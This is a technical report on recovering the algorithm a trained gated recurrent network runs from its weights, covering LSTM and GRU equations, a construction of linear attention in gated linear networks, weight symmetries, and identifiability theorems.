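# Recovering the algorithm of a trained gated recurrent network from its weights

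## Gated recurrent networks and what counts as recovering their algorithm

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time. At each step it combines the new element with its hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous step, to produce the next hidden state. The hidden state is the network's only record of earlier inputs, so it must contain any information about them that later outputs depend on. A gated recurrent network adds gates, which are learned quantities that scale or block other signals in the network by multiplying them element by element.

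The two classic gated designs are the long short-term memory (LSTM) of 1997 and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014. Transformers, which look back at all earlier elements directly, later displaced both from most language work. Gated recurrent layers have since returned in hybrid models, which mix them with Transformer-style attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) describes a hybrid with 48 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Ai2, 30 November 2026) presents five language models in which 80% of the layers are gated recurrent layers.

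Training adjusts the weights of a gated recurrent network until its outputs are good, but nobody writes down the procedure that the network ends up using. Recovering the algorithm means working out that procedure from the trained weights: what information the network stores, how it updates this information, and how it uses it to produce an answer.

Recovering a network's algorithm from its weights is part of mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah and a series of articles that began in 2020, the first of which set out to understand neurons "in terms of their weights". The paper distinguishes two technical senses of the term. The broad sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow sense covers only research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network's intermediate quantities turn its input into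 its output. This report needs the narrow sense, because an algorithm is a claim about which quantity produces which. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it, so recovering the algorithm is like recovering source code from a binary.

### Why recurrent networks have gates

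The plain recurrent network has one update rule:

```
h′ = tanh(U x + V h + b)
```

Here x is the new input, h is the hidden state before the step, and h′ is the hidden state after it. U and V are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

Such networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backwards from the output through the earlier steps, and each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) showed that the signal blows up if the product of the weight and the slope is above 1 in absolute value, and vanishes if it is below 1. With the logistic sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the slope never exceeds 0.25, so any weight smaller than 4 in absolute value shrinks the signal. A weight of 2 at least halves it at every step,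 so less than a millionth remains after 20 steps.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy starts with a unit that feeds its own value back to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing, so error flows back through it unchanged. Without gates, however, the same incoming weight has to both store the inputs that matter and ignore the rest, and training pushes it in conflicting directions. The outgoing weight has the same problem, because it has to deliver the stored value at some moments and keep it from disturbing other units at others. They therefore added an input gate to control writing to the memory and an output gate to control reading from it, both of which depend on context. With these gates, the network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

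The 1997 cell had no way to discard what it had stored. On a continuous stream with no marked endings, the values it stored could grow until the network broke down. *Learning to forget* (2000) added a forget gate so that the cell could learn to reset itself.

### The update equations

The modern LSTM carries two vectors, the hidden state h and the cell state c:

```
forget gate    f  = σ(U_f x + V_f h + b_f)
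input gate     i  = σ(U_i x + V_i h + b_i)
output gate    o  = σ(U_o x + V_o h + b_o)
candidate      c̃  = tanh(U_c x + V_c h + b_c)
cell state     c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ c̃
hidden state   h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′)
```

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Because σ returns a number between 0 and 1, each gate controls what fraction of a value passes through. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, so a high value means remembering, despite the name. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell state, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network.

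Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, wanted something simpler to compute for scoring English–French phrase pairs. Their unit, now known as the GRU, has two gates and no separate cell state:

```
reset gate     r  = σ(U_r x + V_r h + b_r)
update gate    z  = σ(U_z x + V_z h + b_z)
candidate      h̃  = tanh(U_h x + V_h (r ⊙ h) + b_h)
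hidden state   h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ h̃
```

The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The update gate, z, sets how far the state moves towards the candidate. Publications differ on the direction of z. In the equations of Cho and colleagues, a high z keeps the old state, but here it moves the state towards the candidate. In their preliminary experiments, Cho and colleagues got no meaningful result from an ordinary tanh unit without gates.

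One step of a single unit shows how the designs differ. Take an LSTM unit with hidden state h = 0.5, cell state c = 0.8 and input x = 1. Suppose its forget gate has an input weight of 1 and a recurrent weight of 2. The gate's sum is then 1·1 + 2·0.5 = 2, and σ(2) = 0.88. Suppose the other sums are −1 for the input gate, 1 for the candidate and 0 for the output gate, which gives i = 0.27, c̃ = 0.76 and o = 0.5. The new cell state is 0.88·0.8 + 0.27·0.76 = 0.91, and the new hidden state is 0.5·tanh(0.91) = 0.36. The unit has kept 88% of its old cell state, added 27% of the candidate, and output half of the tanh of the new cell state.

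Suppose a GRU unit has the same h and x, with a sum of 0 at the reset gate and −1 at the update gate. Then r = 0.5 and z = 0.27. With an input weight of 1 and a recurrent weight of 2, the candidate is tanh(1·1 + 2·0.5·0.5) = tanh(1.5) = 0.91, and the new state is 0.73·0.5 + 0.27·0.91 = 0.61. The GRU's two fractions, 0.73 and 0.27, must add up to 1 because one gate sets both, whereas separate gates set the LSTM's 0.88 and 0.27. An LSTM can therefore keep its whole cell state and add to it at every step, so the cell state can grow well past 1. A GRU's state is always a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1, so if it starts in that range it stays there.

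Both designs are awkward to analyse, since every gate depends on the state that it helps to change. Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, worked mainly with a simpler class, here called the gated linear network:

```
input gating    gⁱⁿ(x)  = (Wₘⁱⁿ x) ⊙ (Wₓⁱⁿ x)
state update    h′      = λ ⊙ h + gⁱⁿ(x)
output gating   gᵒᵘᵗ(h) = (Wₘᵒᵘᵗ h) ⊙ (Wₓᵒᵘᵗ h)
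output          y       = D gᵒᵘᵗ(h′)
```

A gate in this network is a weighted sum of the signal that multiplies another weighted sum. The network has no sigmoids, so a gate can be negative or larger than 1. Input gating multiplies pairs of weighted sums of the input before storage, output gating does the same with the state after storage, and the matrix D adds up the products. A variant, side gating, multiplies the state by a weighted sum of the current input.

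The retention factor λ has one entry per neuron, and after training it stays the same for every input. A neuron with λ = 1 is a memory neuron, which sums its gated inputs over time. A neuron with λ = 0 is a pass-through neuron, which holds only the current gated input. Suppose a neuron's input gating multiplies the two numbers in each input, and the inputs are (3, 2) and then (1, 4). The products are 6 and 4, so a memory neuron holds 6 and then 10, while a pass-through neuron holds 6 and then 4.

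Zucchet and colleagues chose this simplified class because recent architectures such as Mamba also update their state linearly and put multiplications around the update. Unlike in this class, in Mamba the retention can depend on the input.

### Linear attention

The algorithm that Zucchet and colleagues looked for in their trained networks was linear attention. Attention is the operation by which a Transformer looks things up in earlier parts of a sequence, and linear attention is a version of it that needs only a memory of fixed size. It has three weight matrices. For each input xₜ, the value matrix W_V produces a value vₜ = W_V xₜ (the content to store), the key matrix W_K a key kₜ = W_K xₜ (the label to store it under), and the query matrix W_Q a query qₜ = W_Q xₜ (the label to look up now). A running matrix M collects the key-values:

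```
Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ
yₜ = Mₜ qₜ
```

The term vₜkₜᵀ is an outer product, a matrix containing the product of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. If the layer stores the value (2, 3) under the key (1, 0), and then the value (7, 1) under the key (0, 1), M has the columns (2, 3) and (7, 1). The query (0, 1) then retrieves the second column, (7, 1). Retrieval is exact only when the keys are at right angles and have length 1. When keys overlap, a query retrieves a blend of the stored values.

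Ordinary softmax attention keeps every past key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Linear attention has a fixed-size state and an additive update, so it is also a recurrent network. Each entry of its state M is a running sum of products of two weighted sums of the input, which is what a memory neuron with input gating computes. Zucchet and colleagues used this match to construct weights with which a gated linear network performs linear attention exactly.

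Plain linear attention never removes anything from M, and much of the recent work on recurrent layers consists of gates that repair this. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, set the repairs side by side. Mamba-2 multiplies M by a decay factor, between 0 and 1 and dependent on the input, before each write. DeltaNet first reads what M holds under the current key and subtracts it:

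```
Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + β (vₜ − Mₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ
```

If the layer in the example now stores (4, 4) under the key (0, 1), plain addition changes the second column to (11, 5), the sum of the old and new values. DeltaNet's rule with β = 1 instead replaces the old value with (4, 4). Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Olmicro models, combines this rule with the decay factor.

### Three standards of success

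An analyst who reports that a network "does linear attention" or "counts" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on test data. A stronger claim is that they compute the same function, so their outputs match on every possible input. The strongest claim is that they go through the same internal steps. This requires that the algorithm's variables correspond to quantities inside the network, and that changing one of those quantities has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

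Even in a toy case, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the task is to count the 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and the test strings have at most ten symbols. Network A adds 1 to a memory neuron whenever it reads a 1. Network B does the same, but its neuron cannot rise above 10. Network C counts all the symbols so far in one memory neuron and the 0s in another, and outputs the difference.

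All three networks get a perfect score on the test data. On a string of eleven ones, A and C output 11 but B outputs 10, so B computes a different function, which the test data could not have revealed. A and C give the same output on every string of any length, but they work differently. After the string 1101, both output 3. Setting A's neuron to zero changes its output to 0, while setting C's symbol counter to zero changes its output to −1. Someone who described C as a network that counts ones would have predicted all its normal outputs correctly but would have been wrong about the result of this experiment.

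Requiring identical weights would be too strict. A fourth network could add 2 for every one and halve the total at the end. It differs from A by a weight symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the outputs the same on every input, and any sensible account of its steps would treat the two as the same algorithm. Zucchet and colleagues list several such symmetries in the gated linear network and conclude that it is nearly impossible to retrieve the exact weights. An analyst can hope to recover the algorithm up to symmetry.

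In the main experiment of Zucchet and colleagues, a gated linear network trained to imitate a linear attention layer reached a loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. They said this was not enough to show that the two networks computed the same function, and went on to examine the weights. They were right, since the networks could have agreed on the training distribution but differed outside it, as A and B do after ten symbols.

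Networks outside toy examples can also compute the same function through different steps. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) treats functional equivalence as common among independently trained networks and looks for the internal parts they share. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) studies "interpretive equivalence", meaning whether two models have the same mechanistic interpretation, and gives an algorithm that estimates this without interpreting either model.

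More than one algorithm may meet even the most demanding standard. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks that computed Boolean functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be enumerated. Several different algorithms passed the causal test on the same network. A match of internal steps is therefore strong evidence for an algorithm but does not prove that no other algorithm fits. How much this matters for gated networks depends on how far the weights narrow down the candidates.

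### What weights show that recorded activity cannot

Researchers usually study a network by running it and recording its neurons, but this only shows how the neurons respond to the chosen inputs. The weights determine the response to any input. For example, a neuron with a retention factor λ of 0.9999 keeps 99.7% of what it stored over 32 steps, the length of the training sequences in the imitation experiment, so its trace looks like that of a perfect memory neuron. Over 10,000 steps it keeps only 37%. Someone who reads λ from the weights can calculate this decay without running a long sequence.

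Weights also show what the network uses. A neuron's activity may track a quantity closely, but if every weight leading out of the neuron is zero, that activity does not affect the output. Recorded activity alone is therefore a poor guide to what the network uses. Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read a quantity from recorded activity. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many early probing methods, without proper experimental design, seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

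Some conclusions follow from the equations alone, without looking at the values of the weights. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) point out in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* that the GRU's update gate, z, does not affect where the network can come to rest. At a resting state h′ equals h, and for any z above zero this requires the candidate to equal h as well, so z affects only how fast the state gets there. The reset gate is part of the candidate's formula, so it can move the resting points or create new ones.

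The advantage of analyzing weights shrinks as the network becomes less linear. In an LSTM, the same forget-gate weights can preserve the cell state on one input and erase it on the next, so an analyst can't conclude much from the weights without knowing which states the network enters, information that comes from its activity. In a gated linear network, each neuron has a fixed retention value, which is a large part of why the fullest recovery so far is for that class.

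### The order of the work

When the analyst already has an algorithm in mind, the work runs in five steps.

1. Write the candidate algorithm as a set of weights for the same type of network. The result is a reference construction, which provably runs the algorithm and shows what its weights would look like.
2. Clean up the trained network: remove the neurons that cannot affect the output, and use the weight symmetries to put the rest in a comparable order and scale.
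3. Match the pattern of the remaining weights to the pattern in the reference construction.
4. Test whether the two compute the same function beyond the training data. In a gated linear network all processing consists of sums and products, so what it does with a single input is a polynomial, and comparing coefficients covers inputs of every size.
5. Intervene: change an internal quantity, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

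Step 4 addresses the function the network computes, step 5 addresses its internal steps, and the matching in step 3 is relevant to both. Few studies carry out all five steps, and the others often omit intervention.

Removing a component tests whether the network needs it, so a component can do what the analyst suspected and still appear irrelevant if other parts of the network compensate. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found an example while studying how hybrid language models look up an entry in a short dictionary in the prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, they switched off a block of three recurrent layers just before the attention layer that performs the lookup. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but the share of that layer's attention on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and later attention layers made up for the loss. They then took the block's output from a prompt that asked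 about one entry and inserted it into a prompt that asked about another. In 99 of 100 cases, the model answered the question from the first prompt.

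## Writing a candidate algorithm as network weights

The reference construction of Zucchet and colleagues performs linear attention exactly with a finite number of neurons. Older theorems guarantee that linear recurrent networks can approximate a very wide range of sequence functions, but only as the number of neurons goes to infinity, and they give an analyst no pattern to look for in a trained network.

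### The construction for linear attention

For inputs of d numbers each, linear attention looks like this entry by entry:

```
summed key-values   M[i,j] = Σₛ (W_V xₛ)[i] · (W_K xₛ)[j]    over all steps s up to t
query               q[j]   = (W_Q xₜ)[j]
output              y[i]   = Σⱼ M[i,j] · q[j]
```

The formula contains two multiplications, a sum over time, and a sum over entries. The gated linear network has a part for each operation.

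1. Append a constant 1 to every input. The network has no bias terms, and its input gating always multiplies two weighted sums. The query is only one weighted sum, so it needs a 1 as its partner.
2. Set the input gating. For each pair (i, j), one hidden neuron gets row i of W_V in the matrix Wₓⁱⁿ and row j of W_K in the matrix Wₘⁱⁿ, so it receives the product of value entry i and key entry j. A further d neurons get the rows of W_Q in Wₓⁱⁿ, while Wₘⁱⁿ picks out the constant 1.
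3. Set the retention factors. The d² key-value neurons get λ = 1 and become memory neurons. The d query neurons get λ = 0 and become pass-through neurons.
4. Set the output gating. For each pair (i, j), Wₓᵒᵘᵗ selects memory neuron (i, j), Wₘᵒᵘᵗ selects pass-through neuron j, and the gate multiplies them.
5. Set the readout. Row i of D has a 1 for every product that belongs to output i and a 0 elsewhere, so it adds up M[i,j]·q[j] over j.

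The network needs all of these parts to multiply the same number of inputs as linear attention. Each term of linear attention is a product of three input numbers: two from a past token, through its value and key, and one from the current token, through the query. A network without input gating, or without output gating, multiplies at most two input numbers. A network with both but without the constant 1 always multiplies four, so doubling every token would multiply its output by 16, while the output of linear attention would be multiplied by 8.

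Linear attention also determines the retention factors. A neuron with factor λ weights an input from s steps ago by λˢ. Linear attention gives every past key-value the same weight, which requires λ = 1, and uses only the current step's query, which requires λ = 0. Neurons with other factors cannot be combined to replace these, because no weighted sum of other powers λˢ stays constant for all s. If a network that computes linear attention has such neurons, their effects on the output must cancel.

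### A worked example

Take d = 2, let W_V, W_K and W_Q all be identity matrices, and feed in the tokens (1, 2) and (3, 1). With the constant appended, the inputs are (1, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The network has six hidden neurons, and its input weights are:

```
          Wₓⁱⁿ         Wₘⁱⁿ        λ
M₁₁     1  0  0      1  0  0      1
M₁₂     1  0  0      0  1  0      1
M₂₁     0  1  0      1  0  0      1
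M₂₂     0  1  0      0  1  0      1
q₁      1  0  0      0  0  1      0
q₂      0  1  0      0  0  1      0
```

The neurons then hold these numbers:

| Neuron | Receives | After (1, 2) | After (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁₁ | x₁ · x₁ | 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| M₁₂ | x₁ · x₂ | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| M₂₁ | x₂ · x₁ | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| M₂₂ | x₂ · x₂ | 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| q₁ | x₁ · 1 | 1 | 3 |
| q₂ | x₂ · 1 | 2 | 1 |

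The output weights pair each memory neuron with its query entry and add the products in twos:

```
              Wₓᵒᵘᵗ                 Wₘᵒᵘᵗ
M₁₁·q₁    1 0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 1 0
M₁₂·q₂    0 1 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 1          D =  1 1 0 0
M₂₁·q₁    0 0 1 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 1 0               0 0 1 1
M₂₂·q₂    0 0 0 1 0 0          0 0 0 0 0 1
```

At step two the four products are 30, 5, 15 and 5, so the output is (35, 20). Computing linear attention directly, by multiplying the key-value matrix [[10, 5], [5, 5]] by the query (3, 1), also gives (35, 20).

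The published formulas for the construction contain two errors. In the formula for Wₓᵒᵘᵗ, the column index runs only up to d, but it must run up to d². With the formula as published, the network reads only M₁₁ and M₁₂ and outputs (35, 0). The published update rule also uses the hidden state from before the current token has entered it, so at step two the network would still output (5, 10), the answer for step one.

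### How many neurons the algorithm needs

The plain construction uses d² + d hidden neurons. That comes to six in the example and 20 for d = 4, the input size in the main imitation experiment. This version is the easiest to understand but not the smallest. In the example, M₁₂ and M₂₁ hold the same number at every step, so the network needs only one of them.

Zucchet and colleagues show that this saving is available well beyond identity matrices. The output of linear attention is

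```
y = W_V (Σₛ xₛ xₛᵀ) W_Kᵀ W_Q xₜ
```

so the key and query matrices matter only through the product W_Kᵀ W_Q. If W_V is invertible, one can replace the key matrix by W_V and the query matrix by W_V⁻ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q. Their product is W_Vᵀ W_V⁻ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q, which is W_Kᵀ W_Q again, so the layer still computes the same function. Keys and values are now equal, which makes M symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has only d(d+1)/2 separate entries. With the d pass-through neurons, the total is d(d+1)/2 + d. That is five neurons for d = 2 and 14 for d = 4.

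The formula also allows the network to store the sum of xₛxₛᵀ, which is always symmetric, and leave W_V to the readout. The count of d(d+1)/2 + d is then enough for any linear attention layer, invertible or not. If all three matrices are invertible, no smaller number will do, because the outputs for future queries can depend on every entry of the symmetric matrix and the network must keep them all.

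Symmetry saves multiplications as well. The plain construction has d² products in its output gating, but for d = 2 three are enough:

```
a = M₁₂ (q₁ + q₂)       b = (M₁₁ − M₁₂) q₁       c = (M₂₂ − M₁₂) q₂
y₁ = a + b              y₂ = a + c
```

In the example, a = 5·4 = 20, b = 5·3 = 15 and c = 0·1 = 0, which again gives (35, 20). The same trick works for any d and reduces the number of products from d² to d(d+1)/2. A trained network with fewer than d² product neurons may therefore still compute linear attention.

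Attention layers with low-rank matrices need fewer neurons still. A matrix has rank r if its outputs span only r dimensions, however many numbers it takes in. By changing the basis in which the network stores the key-values, Zucchet and colleagues reduce M to rank(W_V) rows and rank(W_Kᵀ W_Q) columns. The query then needs only rank(W_Kᵀ W_Q) entries, so the total is at most

```
rank(W_Kᵀ W_Q) · (rank(W_V) + 1)
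```

For d = 12 with both ranks equal to 6, this gives 6 · 7 = 42 neurons, compared with 156 for the plain construction and 90 for the symmetric one. The formula is an upper bound because it ignores symmetry. If the input directions that the values depend on share s dimensions with those that the keys depend on, a further s(s−1)/2 memory neurons are redundant. Two randomly chosen six-dimensional subspaces of a twelve-dimensional space share no dimensions, so the count for them remains 42. At full rank, s equals d, and the corrected formula gives d(d+1)/2 + d, the same as the symmetric construction.

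These counts make the hypothesis testable. In the main imitation experiment, the student had 100 hidden neurons, far more than any version of the construction needs. Removing its unused neurons should leave 16 memory neurons and four pass-through neurons if it had learned the plain version, or 10 and four if it had learned the symmetric version. Zucchet and colleagues found 10 and four. Fewer than 14 neurons in total would have refuted the hypothesis for a full-rank teacher, since no gated linear network that small can compute the function. The counts also imply that the error should stay high for students below the minimum size and can vanish only above it.

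A matching neuron count is weaker evidence about the internal steps. The function alone determines the minimum, so any gated linear network that computes this function with the fewest possible neurons has 14, however an analyst explains its workings. The rest of the argument has to rely on the split into factors of 1 and 0 and the pattern of the weights between the neurons.

### Side gating and the cost in parameters

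The pass-through neurons do nothing except carry the query from the input to the output gating. Side gating makes them unnecessary, because the current input reaches the multiplication directly:

```
y = D ((Wˢⁱᵈᵉ x) ⊙ h′)
```

The row of Wˢⁱᵈᵉ for memory neuron (i, j) is row j of W_Q. In the example, Wˢⁱᵈᵉ turns the token (3, 1) into (3, 1, 3, 1), and multiplying this elementwise by the memory neurons (10, 5, 5, 5) gives the same products as before, 30, 5, 15 and 5. The constant 1 and the pass-through neurons are no longer needed. Zucchet and colleagues regard side gating as a stronger built-in bias towards linear attention, and note that Mamba has it and LSTMs have it indirectly.

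Side gating is also much cheaper. Each of the two output-gating matrices in the plain construction has d² rows and d² + d columns, so the number of parameters grows with the fourth power of d. With side gating it grows with the third power. Adding up all the matrices and the retention factors gives:

| Network | Formula | d = 4 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3d² | 48 | 30,000 |
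| Side-gating construction | 4d³ + d² | 272 | 4.01 million |
| Plain construction | 2d⁴ + 5d³ + 5d² + 3d | 924 | 205 million |

Nearly all of the plain construction's parameters are zeros. Each row of the output-gating matrices contains a single 1, so for d = 4 only 32 of their 640 entries are nonzero. The network still needs the other entries because its design doesn't fix in advance which neurons to multiply together. Zucchet and colleagues call this partly a negative result, since imitating attention takes roughly the square of the number of parameters that attention has.

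Low rank would make the construction much smaller. With d = 100 and both ranks equal to 10, it needs 110 hidden neurons and about 54,000 parameters, down from 205 million. The paper leaves open whether attention layers in practice have ranks this low.

### Different weights, same function

A trained network will almost never contain the matrices above, even if it runs exactly this algorithm, because the gated linear network has many weight symmetries:

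| Change | What has to change with it |
|---|---|
| Swap a row of one gating matrix with the same row of its partner | Nothing, since a·b = b·a |
| Multiply a gating row by a number c | Divide the partner row by c |
| Reorder the hidden neurons | Reorder λ and the columns of both output-gating matrices in the same way |
| Multiply what a hidden neuron receives by c | Divide its columns in both output-gating matrices by c |
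| Reorder the products | Reorder the columns of D in the same way |
| Replace W_Q by P W_Q, for any invertible matrix P | Apply P⁻¹ where the output gating reads the pass-through neurons |

Mixing the queries is the change most likely to mislead someone who looks at single neurons. If P is [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the pass-through neurons at step two of the example hold 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 1. The output gating recovers 3 as half their sum and 1 as half their difference, so the output is still (35, 20). Neither neuron holds a query entry any more, so the right test is whether some weighted sum of the pass-through neurons gives each entry.

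Memory neurons allow less mixing, because each can store only a product of two weighted sums, computed by one pair of gating rows. For example, a neuron can store x₁² − x₂², which equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), but not x₁² + x₂², which is not the product of any two real weighted sums. Even so, a network can rebuild M from many different sets of d(d+1)/2 such products, and the entries of M are only one of these sets.

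The network can also spread one multiplication over several product neurons. For instance, ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², so two neurons that each compute a square can replace one that computes ab. This changes the number of neurons as well as their weights, so a cleanup that only reorders and rescales rows won't undo it.

### Permutations and sign flips in LSTMs and GRUs

LSTMs and GRUs have fewer obvious symmetries because the sigmoid and tanh prevent rescaling. For example, doubling the input to a tanh does not double its output. Two kinds of change to the weights still leave the network's output the same, and both follow from the update equations.

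The first is reordering. The sigmoid, the tanh and the gates all act on each unit separately, so relabelling the units before these operations has the same effect as relabelling them afterwards. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units. For every gate and for the candidate, make these replacements:

```
U → P U        b → P b        V → P V Pᵀ        readout W → W Pᵀ
```

The hidden state h then becomes P h at every step, an LSTM's cell state c becomes P c, and the readout undoes the reordering. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) lists what must be reordered together in an LSTM: the rows of the four input matrices and four recurrent matrices, all the biases, the columns of the recurrent matrices, and the columns of the next layer's input matrices.

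Their experiments also show that a network does not easily learn this symmetry. They trained several kinds of network to read an LSTM's weights and summarize what the LSTM does. Even after training, a network that read the weights as one long list and a Transformer that read them neuron by neuron both gave different summaries for reordered copies of the same LSTM. A design with this symmetry built in gave the same summary for each copy.

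Herrmann and colleagues mention sign flips only in passing, but the derivation is short. It depends on the fact that tanh is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Let S be a diagonal matrix with −1 for each unit to flip and 1 for the others. The replacements are:

```
candidate    U → S U        b → S b        V → S V S
gates        U and b stay as they are      V → V S
readout      W → W S
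```

Suppose the state was h before the flip and is S h after it. Each gate computes V S S h, which is V h, so the gate values don't change. The candidate's sum changes sign for the flipped units, and so does its tanh. In an LSTM, the cell state f ⊙ c + i ⊙ c̃ and its tanh therefore change sign for those units, and the next hidden state is again S times the original one. In a GRU, r ⊙ S h equals S (r ⊙ h), so the candidate flips in the same way, and h′ flips too because it is a weighted average of the candidate and the previous state, which have both flipped.

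The LSTM unit from the earlier numerical example can serve as a check. After the flip, it starts from h = −0.5 and c = −0.8, and its forget gate has a recurrent weight of −2. The gate's sum is 1·1 + (−2)·(−0.5) = 2, as before, so the gate still keeps 88% of the cell state. The candidate is −0.76, and the unit ends with a cell state of −0.91 and a hidden state of −0.36. A unit that counts downwards is therefore equivalent to one that counts upwards.

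A layer with n units has 2ⁿ · n! combinations of reorderings and flips. For n = 10, that is about 3.7 billion weight settings with identical behavior. This set is finite, whereas the rescalings in a gated linear network form a continuous family. An LSTM can also be rescaled approximately when its signals are small, because tanh(a) is almost equal to a near zero. Scaling up a unit's candidate a little and scaling down all the weights applied to its output to compensate barely changes the network's outputs.

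### When the function fixes the weights

The symmetries so far show that different weights can give the same function. To conclude anything from a failed match, an analyst needs the converse: whether two networks with the same function always differ by a known symmetry. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), proved this for recurrent networks without gates. Their networks run in continuous time:

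```
dx/dt = −x + φ(A x + B u)        y = C x        x = 0 at the start
```

Here x is the state, u the input and y the output, and φ is an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. The theorem also covers two variants, one without the term −x and one with B u outside φ. Suppose two such networks with the same φ satisfy the conditions below and give the same output for every input signal. Then they have the same number of neurons, and reordering neurons and flipping their signs can turn one network into the other. If φ is not odd, the networks can differ only in the order of their neurons.

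The conditions, for an odd φ, are as follows:

- The function φ is smooth, with φ(0) = 0, a nonzero slope at 0, a second derivative of 0 there, and some higher derivative that is not 0. The tanh qualifies and a linear function does not.
- Every entry of B is nonzero, and no two neurons have input weights that agree in absolute value for every input.
- The network is controllable, which means that B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B together have rank n. In the linear version of the network, the input can then push the state in any direction.
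- The network is observable, which means that C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ together have rank n. Every direction of the state then shows up in the output sooner or later.

(The variant with B u outside φ also needs an invertible A, and the condition on B applies to AB.) Almost all weight settings satisfy the conditions on the weights, because the exceptions are solutions to particular polynomial equations.

A case with one neuron shows why the result holds. Let the state grow at the rate φ(b u), and let the output be c times the state. A second network with weights b* and c* behaves identically only if c φ(b u) = c* φ(b* u) for every u. Comparing the slopes at zero gives c b = c* b*. With tanh, comparing the third derivatives at zero also gives c b³ = c* b*³. If neither weight is zero, dividing one equation by the other gives b² = b*², so the weights agree up to a sign. With a linear φ, only the first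 equation applies, so the pairs b = 1, c = 2 and b = 2, c = 1 behave identically. With tanh, the outputs of these two networks grow at different rates, 1.52 and 0.96 at u = 1.

This is why the theorem does not cover the gated linear network. Albertini and Sontag recall that in linear systems without gates, any invertible change of variables in the state leaves the behavior unchanged. The rescalings and query mixing in the table above are the part of that freedom that remains in the gated network. The counting networks discussed earlier show a related problem. Network C outputs the difference between two counters, so adding 1 to both does not change any later output. C is therefore not observable, and that is how it can compute the same function as network A, which has a single counter.

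The trained networks in this field run in discrete steps, and Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, proved a similar theorem for them. Their update is

```
x′ = D x + φ(A x + B u)
```

where D is diagonal and acts like a fixed retention factor for each neuron. With D = 0 this is the plain recurrent network without its bias. The proof asks more of φ, which must be odd, have infinitely many nonzero derivatives at 0 and flatten out for large inputs. It asks less of the weights. Every neuron must have some nonzero output weight, no neuron's row of B may be zero or equal to plus or minus another neuron's row, and the pair (A + D, B) must be controllable.

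Within these classes, two networks that compute the same function also go through the same internal steps, up to relabelling and signs, so two of the standards of success are equivalent. However, both theorems require exact agreement on every input, and neither bounds how far the weights can differ when the outputs agree only approximately, as they do after training. Albertini and Sontag list the effect of noise among the problems for further research.

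The exceptional weight settings also deserve attention. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies them in feed-forward networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. A network is reducible if some hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero, has an incoming weight of zero (so its output is constant), or always has the same output as another unit or its negative. If two units have the same output, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function, so weights of 1 and 2 are equivalent to 5 and −2. The weight settings that compute the same function as a reducible network form a connected set instead of separate points. If half of the units or fewer would be enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two of these settings.

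Randomly drawn weights are almost never reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training does not draw weights at random and may well favor reducible ones. For example, the gated student network in the imitation experiment could lose 86 of its 100 hidden neurons without changing its function. Comparing weights makes sense only after removing this redundancy. For the tanh networks, Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that eliminates it completely by removing or merging redundant units, flipping signs until all incoming weights are positive, and sorting the units. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the procedure gives the same result for both.

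It is much less clear whether a comparable result holds for LSTMs and GRUs. Albertini and Sontag's proofs rely on a state update that applies one activation function to one weighted sum, whereas a gated cell multiplies several such results together. The theorems also require φ(0) = 0, which the logistic sigmoid in the gates violates because σ(0) = 0.5, and they leave out biases, which gated cells normally have. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) linked unique weights to observability but considered that property hard to verify for LSTMs. They left a rigorous analysis to future work and instead measured how single cells respond to steps and sine waves.

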